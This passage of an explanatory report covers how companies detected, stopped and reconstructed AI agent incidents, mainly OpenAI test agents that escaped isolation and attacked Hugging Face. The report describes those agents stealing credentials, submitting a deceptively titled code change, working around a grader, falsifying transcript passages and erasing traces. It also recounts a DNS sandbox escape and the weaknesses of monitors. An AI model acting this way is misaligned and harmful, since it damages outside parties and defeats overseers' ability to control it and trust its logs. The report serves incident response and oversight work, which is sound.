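Smartmania gives no date for OpenAI's discovery and doesn't mention whether a log or an Australian official revealed the access. But OpenAI's admission means the company knew something before it told the authorities, so part of the delay came after detection, and a better monitor would not have shortened that part.

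Anthropic also found that its models had attacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the misconfigured evaluations went back to April and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions Anthropic's disclosure and a similar one by Meta, but not who noticed the incidents or how. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI announced its own role in the Hugging Face breach. That news may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records, but this is only a guess from the timing.

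A later escape at OpenAI took far less time to detect. A model in training used DNS queries, the lookups that translate website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to The Tribune, OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human began reviewing it three minutes later. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the escape to 20 September. OpenAI had made it public by 25 September.

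| Incident | Event | Company noticed | Made public | Days to noticing | Days to disclosure | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | From 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 | 10 for OpenAI | An alert about other activity, then Hugging Face's findings |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Not stated | Apology on 28 September | Unknown | 90 to 119 | Not stated |
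| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Not stated | 30 July | Unknown | 91 to 120 from the earliest | Not stated |
| OpenAI's DNS escape | 20 September | Same day | By 25 September | 0 | 5 at most | An automated monitor |

The other cases only partly fit the pattern from Hugging Face. The Australian and Anthropic incidents were disclosed after long delays, but without discovery dates, outsiders can't tell whether staff left the records unread or read them and kept quiet. The September case is better evidence that monitoring matters, because the same company detected an escape within minutes once its monitors covered the run.

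The table's four incidents are also a poor sample, because the table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. California has sued OpenAI for allegedly ignoring warning signs. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. If that is right, the published cases are a minority, and their delays may not be typical.

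Companies may also have little legal pressure to disclose quickly. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a provider puts a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports.

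### How much of this is hindsight

Readers of the chronology know how the incident ended. On 27 June, the responders had an odd alert from a test that was meant to produce attacks, and they had presumably seen many alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the responders had no precedent for it. Researchers who now search millions of rollouts for similar behaviour have the advantage of knowing what to look for.

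OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day says "should have". The Next Web's headline goes further than either, but an earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach. The 5 July response did not prevent it, even though responders took the service offline.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that an attack on Hugging Face seems predictable only in hindsight, but that is a much weaker defence for not stopping the test, because that decision didn't require anyone to predict the target. OpenAI had designed the environment to keep agents off the internet, and in May a team saw that this isolation was failing. On 27 June, responders confirmed that agents were using a package service as a route into the network. If OpenAI had written a rule in April such as "stop any run that breaks out of its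 isolation", it would have applied to what the team saw in May, even though nobody knew then what would happen in July.

OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts it received that spring or how many proved harmless. If there were hundreds, stopping every run might have made testing impossible. But a company can usually repeat an interrupted test, while it can't recall data from another company's servers, so even a fairly high rate of unnecessary stops would probably be justified for this kind of alert.

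The September escape is the strongest evidence against the objection, because the monitor and the reviewer had to assess it before anyone knew how it would end. But it is only one success, and OpenAI chose to publicise it.

### Giving each alert an owner

On 5 July, the leaders did not have the facts that responders had established on 27 June. A company can reduce this risk by assigning each alert to a named person, who must record a decision and the reason for it and who remains responsible until someone else formally takes over. The record should also list earlier alerts from the same system. With that list, a responder opening the Artifactory case on 5 July would have found the port sweep and the message board within minutes.

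OpenAI plans something similar. It is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Restarts deserve particular attention after what happened in July. Before approving one, the person responsible should have to review every open alert about the workload and confirm that both the cause and the damage are gone.

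The information also has to reach people who can change the training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour across a training run and using them to decide whether to continue or modify it. The agents first used the message board during training, so using such signs the same way in May might have changed how the research model developed.

### Authority to stop a run

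NIST's SI-4 requires an organisation to give monitoring information to named people, but those people may have no power to stop anything. On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC and was investigated promptly, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained full control of a machine underneath their environment.

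Under OpenAI's new rule, the system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the system had rated the 27 June alert as that severe, the responders would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI was also working on software that stops an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and on tools that can halt every run of a given type across the company.

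The rule should stay limited to severe alerts, or false alarms would stop work constantly.

The 30-minute limit also starts only after an alert. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI reviews its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space in its context window. Because turns can be long, the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even with both limits, an agent could act for about an hour, plus the time the monitor needs to investigate, before anyone had to stop it.

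### Drills with planted events

Planting a harmless instruction can test both the monitor and the people who respond to its alerts. Maria's employer could send its support agent an email with hidden instructions to forward a fake refund file to an address the company controls. The test should run at an inconvenient time, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the people on call. It ends when somebody suspends the agent, and the company fails the test if an alert appears but nobody responds.

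OpenAI plans to add tripwires (decoys that no legitimate process should touch) and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its new sandboxes, and the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

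On 27 June, the alert worked, but people decided to carry on. Attacks on a sandbox would not have exposed this failure because they test whether agents can get out. Nor would replays, which test whether software raises an alert. An unannounced drill can expose this kind of failure, especially if the planted event is ambiguous enough for the people on call to plausibly dismiss it.

### Measuring time to detection

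The total delay between an event and the end of the activity has three parts:

total delay = (alert − event) + (start of review − alert) + (stop − start of review)

In the September DNS escape, the first part of the delay lasted at most 15 minutes and the second lasted 3 minutes. On 19 July, the second and third parts together took about five and a half hours. On 27 June, no one stopped the incident, so the delay never ended. A company that measures only how quickly its software raises alerts would have recorded 27 June as a success.

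Averages can hide the worst failures for the same reason. Suppose a company plants 20 events, detects 12 of them with a median delay of 10 minutes, and never notices the other 8. Reporting a median detection time of 10 minutes would be very misleading, because that figure covers only the 12 detected events. "We stopped 12 of 20 within an hour" is harder to misread.

The target for how soon logs are reviewed should depend on how quickly an agent can do damage. At Hugging Face, the agents spread from one container to several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a daily log review could have come too late, and a weekly one almost certainly would have. Reviewing the logs after an email agent has sent a message can't stop a leak, so the company has to block the action beforehand.

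## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Once an agent has been stopped, the company still has to explain what the agent did. Investigators spend much of their time finding out what the records cover, because software wrote them before anyone knew what questions would come up. The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best public test of how well such reconstruction works. Outside researchers reconstructed the incident from OpenAI's transcripts, and Hugging Face, the victim, also did so from its own side.

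### The steps of a reconstruction

If Maria's employer investigated the leak of refunds.csv, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. The retailer stops scheduled deletion and copies the logs, the customer's email and the agent's settings before anyone repairs anything.
2. Define the scope. It decides which dates, agents and systems to examine and which questions to answer.
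3. Select the transcripts. It looks for every run that read message 8841 or sent mail to the attacker's address, as well as Maria's.
4. Order the events. It follows the links between records and uses timestamps where there are no links.
5. Link the actors. It establishes which agent, account and person were behind each action.
6. Interpret the actions. It reads the inputs, the outputs and any reasoning to work out why the agent sent the file.
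7. Test rival explanations. Maria might have asked for the file earlier in the session, or a bug might have attached the wrong one.
8. State what is missing. It lists the gaps in the records and the conclusions that depend on them.

Investigators rarely finish this in one pass. If linking the actors reveals a second agent, the scope was too narrow and they have to start the search again.

### What developers and deployers should hand over

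Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups, each needing different evidence. System factors are choices in the agent's design and training, such as the retailer's filter that ignores attachments. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as the customer's email. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, such as treating a stranger's text as an instruction. The term "cognitive error" doesn't assume that the model has a human-like mind.

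EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Copilot may have misidentified the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have correctly identified it as outside text and followed it anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Public accounts of the flaw don't establish which happened. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

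Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every model and scaffolding component, with times and anonymised identifiers |
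| System | Exact version, public documentation, settings that aren't sensitive | Internal documentation and a log of changes to training, model and scaffolding |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | What the agent attempted, what came back, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The state of the tools is probably the easiest thing to forget to record. A transcript may show that a shopping agent clicked "buy" without showing that an earlier session had left a second television in the basket. Change logs show whether the problem started with an update.

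For severe incidents, the paper also proposes that companies give investigators secure access to the system itself, for instance by letting them work on site. EchoLeak is a weak test of these proposals because the analysis had to rely on public information. OpenAI gave outsiders much of this access a year later.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

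OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the report can't explain why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that every important redaction was marked. METR admits that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

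The team had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had set up in Artifactory. It had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the team reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

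#### Choosing the transcripts

For the first two visits, the team had far fewer transcripts, about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. METR then drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found authors for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

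A search for the steps of an intrusion probably finds mostly agents that did something dramatic and misses those that shared files, answered questions or tested an idea that failed. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, looking for the board's name in ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. It found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

The larger set changed both the numbers and the findings, because the team could now see who had written and read each message and follow projects involving hundreds of agents. The team estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

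A simple text search also lets an outsider tell what it leaves out. For example, it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the main board. METR found agents communicating in other places, but its scans suggested that this was a small share of the total.

#### Estimating the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them all within the available time and computing power. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. If two known times t₁ and t₂ are n steps apart, the estimate for step k is

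t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) · k/n

Suppose an agent checks the clock at 10:00 and again 40 steps later, at 10:20. The formula puts step 10 at 10:05. But if step 3 was a download that took 15 minutes and the other steps split the remaining five minutes evenly, step 10 happened at about 10:16.

To measure such errors, the team hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. METR points out that known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weak measure of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times the team had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten it had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

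The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show that the agents' interest moved from the test's scoring system to Hugging Face over a day or two, but not to show which of two agents had an idea first if they wrote about it a minute apart. NIST's AU-3 requires audit records to establish when an event occurred. If the log had met that requirement for every action, the team would not have needed to reconstruct the times.

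#### Linking messages to agents

Because the agents chose their own names on the board, the team at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. A reader who took the name for a project stage would have missed one of the most influential agents in the incident. An identifier assigned by OpenAI's software and attached to every message would have prevented the mistake.

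With the larger set of transcripts, the team tried to trace another 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, it found the agent, or an agent's script, but not the moment of writing. The remaining message had no identifiable author. METR reasonably concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, because if the true share were only 95%, a random sample would match 99 or more messages out of 100 less than 4% of the time. The sample can't measure the share of agents that only read the board, because those agents wrote nothing to trace.

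METR's estimate for the activity itself is lower, a bit over 90%, because most transcripts were missing small parts. Some ended early, and in others the agent's container had reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent history. One agent found its own messages on the board, though they were missing from its transcript, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

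Agents had also falsified small passages in more than 7% of the transcripts. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it observed no tampering that changed the logs its graders and monitors receive.

#### Letting AI agents read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and spot-checked its work.

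The AI readers made errors that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. One left out a large part of the data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title, and the reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

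Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records is also awkward because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

Missed cases are a bigger problem than false positives if the false positives are few enough to check. When the team searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, the AI readers returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. None of those agents went on to alert anyone. Nobody can check the cases a reader never reports, and a few missed cases could change the answer to a question like this one. A company could estimate the miss rate by adding transcripts with known events to the set being searched. It should also use a model from a different developer for part of the reading and require an exact location in the transcript for every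 claim.

METR expects that a careful human with enough time would have made far fewer errors. But it says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI, so the realistic alternative was to read a tiny sample.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the intrusion into the company's systems to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had identified the kind of attacker it faced four days before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI.

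Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a technical timeline of the incident. According to the passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face complained about how much evidence defenders now have to interpret.

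The main source was the agents' own logs, which were still on a code sandbox they had taken over and used as a base, rather than on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face matched those logs with the ones from its platform. The company was lucky, because if the attacker had deleted the sandbox's logs, it would have had only what its own systems had recorded. The total includes only what investigators could recover, so it may not show the full size of the attack.

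The two investigations give different starting dates because they define the incident differently. The replay accompanying Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July, with activity confined to the outside sandbox. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, when agents found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Both dates are defensible, but the choice changes the detection time by two days, so companies' detection times are comparable only if they define the start of an incident the same way.

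Hugging Face also used AI, including the open-weight model GLM 5.2, to read the evidence. According to Elastic, a security company, hosted models had blocked its forensic material, presumably because commands from a real attack look like a request for help with one. METR's team had a similar problem until OpenAI gave it a version without the filters. Companies should find out before an incident which models will process malicious commands.

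#### What each side could establish

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on Hugging Face's servers? | Platform logs showed the effects | Transcripts showed the commands and the replies the agents received |
| How many agents took part? | The timeline describes "the agent" | About 700 |
| Who ran them? | The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server was a clue | OpenAI's own test records |
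| Why did they attack? | An inference from what they looked for | The agents' stated reasoning |
| Were the stolen credentials still valid? | Hugging Face had already revoked them | Unknown until OpenAI asked |

Access to an agent's reasoning can change the conclusion about its motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR read the reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring system worked. Many were already convinced that their task had no solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them. Hugging Face would have had difficulty telling the two motives apart from its side, because an agent might search the same private files for either purpose.

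The agents' reasoning wasn't enough by itself either. They believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answer in the wrong way, and much of their effort went into getting around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched such a check on. The transcripts alone would show an investigator what the agents were trying to get around, but not that the check was inactive.

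#### How a credential joined the two accounts

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already revoked. This request connected the two companies' accounts of the incident.

The credential worked as the shared identifier that the two sets of logs otherwise lacked. A long random key is ideal for this, since two companies are extremely unlikely to find the same one by coincidence. Victims could make such matches faster by circulating hashes of the keys an attacker had used. Another company could then search its logs for the same hashes, without either side sending a working key by email. This only works if the logs contain the key's hash, so a company that redacts credentials before writing its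 records should keep one. (Hashing is safe here because, unlike phone numbers, long random keys are too numerous to guess.)

#### What outsiders could recover

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents also stored tools, command output and stolen files. Researchers listed 544 objects and retrieved 510. The uploads cover about eight and a half hours of an operation that lasted roughly 108 hours, so they document one busy period in great detail and almost none of the rest.

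Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, uses only public information. It reports that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face, searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test and tried to remove traces of their work. The companies' accounts had left out this behaviour. However, public evidence over-represents whatever agents happened to store in the open, and it can't be used to count how many agents did something.

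### Running a step again

Investigators use "replay" to mean two things. One is playing back a log, which shows the recorded events in order without running anything, as Hugging Face's animation does. The other is rerunning a step, which gives the model the same input again to see what it does. A rerun can test an explanation, but it requires much more than the log, which is all that playback needs.

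To rerun the step at which Maria's support agent asked for the mail tool, the retailer would need the same version of the scaffolding, the settings for that call, and the exact text sent to the model, including the descriptions of the available tools. If the model was closed, the retailer would also need the encrypted reasoning from earlier steps. Somebody would still have to be running the same version of the model. METR couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing any explanation of the model's behaviour by experiment.

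#### Why the same input can give a different output

Outputs usually vary because the model picks tokens at random. Setting the temperature to 0 should prevent this, because the model then always picks the highest-scoring token. In practice, the outputs of hosted models can still vary because of differences in the arithmetic.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0, because the 1 is lost when added to such a large number. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the software divides up its sums, which slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose the other one, and everything it writes afterwards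 depends on that choice.

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt varied. It sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them stated that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the model ran more slowly.

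A deployer can't reproduce the original batch because it included other customers' requests. So a rerun in which the support agent doesn't ask for refunds.csv doesn't show that the log is wrong. A single rerun in which it does ask is also only weak evidence that the log is right.

Many reruns are more informative than one. Suppose the retailer runs the step 100 times with the customer's email and 100 times with the hidden instruction removed. If the agent asks to send the file in 60 of the runs with the instruction and in none of the others, the instruction almost certainly causes this model to make the request. Zero requests in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The retailer can learn from these reruns how the model tends to respond to that input, but it needs the log to establish what the model did for Maria.

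#### Why the surroundings can't be run again

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce the incident, because the agent's next input depends on what its tools return, and the systems those tools act on have changed. Somebody may have emptied the inbox, revoked the credentials or fixed the flaw. Investigators also should not repeat an action that was itself harmful, such as sending a refund file to an attacker.

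The normal solution is to disconnect the tools and feed the model the recorded results. Wang and colleagues describe SymTrace, a system that replays a run unchanged up to a chosen point and then makes one local change, so earlier random variation can't explain a different outcome.

Replaying a run from logged results works until the new run departs from the original. If the agent asks to open a file that it didn't open in the original run, the log contains no result to give it. The investigator then has to stop or build a simulation, which would make the rest of the run partly reflect the investigator's guesses. This would happen almost at once with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because hundreds of them were reading each other's messages, so a change to one agent's message could change the input of many others.

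### Naming the agent and the step at fault

Researchers are trying to automate failure attribution, the last part of an investigation. It involves reading the transcript of a failed task to identify the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. Wang and colleagues list 16 systems for diagnosing failures, none of which works while the agent is still running.

Most studies use a benchmark called Who&When, which contains transcripts from teams of AI agents and labels from human experts. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, some methods did worse than guessing. The best method for finding the agent that made this error was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

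RAFFLES, a system published later that year, has a language model propose a faulty step, has others criticise the proposal, and repeats the process. It correctly identified both the agent and the step in over 43% of cases where software had designed the team of agents, compared with a previous best of 16.6%. For teams designed by hand, it did so in a little over 20% of cases, compared with 8.8%.

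These results come from older models, and current ones may well do better. But the test is also easier than an investigation like METR's, because the system knows from the start that a failure occurred and the test is built on the assumption that one step caused it. METR was right not to name a culprit, since the attack on Hugging Face had no single decisive step. One agent found the credentials, another first got its own code to run on the servers, and the agent called PHASEONE had organised much of the earlier work without doing either.

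Even in Maria's case, which step counts as the cause depends on who is asking. The leak would not have happened if the model had ignored the hidden text, if the filter had checked the attachment, or if mail policy 9 had required approval. A system that has to name one step would probably choose the model's request for the mail tool, because that is the visible error in the transcript. It could choose the policy only if the transcript contained it.

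Some newer methods test the causes they suggest. DoVer edits the suspect message or plan and reruns everything after it. In tests on general assistant tasks, it turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or rejected 30% to 60% of its hypotheses about the cause. A successful edit is better evidence than a language model's untested diagnosis, but it shows only that the change was sufficient, since a different edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

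Another system, FAMAS, runs the same task many times and gives a high suspicion score to actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. This suits recurring faults, such as an agent regularly misreading dates, but is much less useful for a leak that happened once.

At these accuracies, automated attribution is useful for deciding which steps to read first. If a system ranks the steps of a 200-step run by how suspicious they look and its first guess is wrong, the investigator loses a few minutes. It would be reckless to use the same ranking to decide whether the retailer, the model's provider or Maria was to blame.
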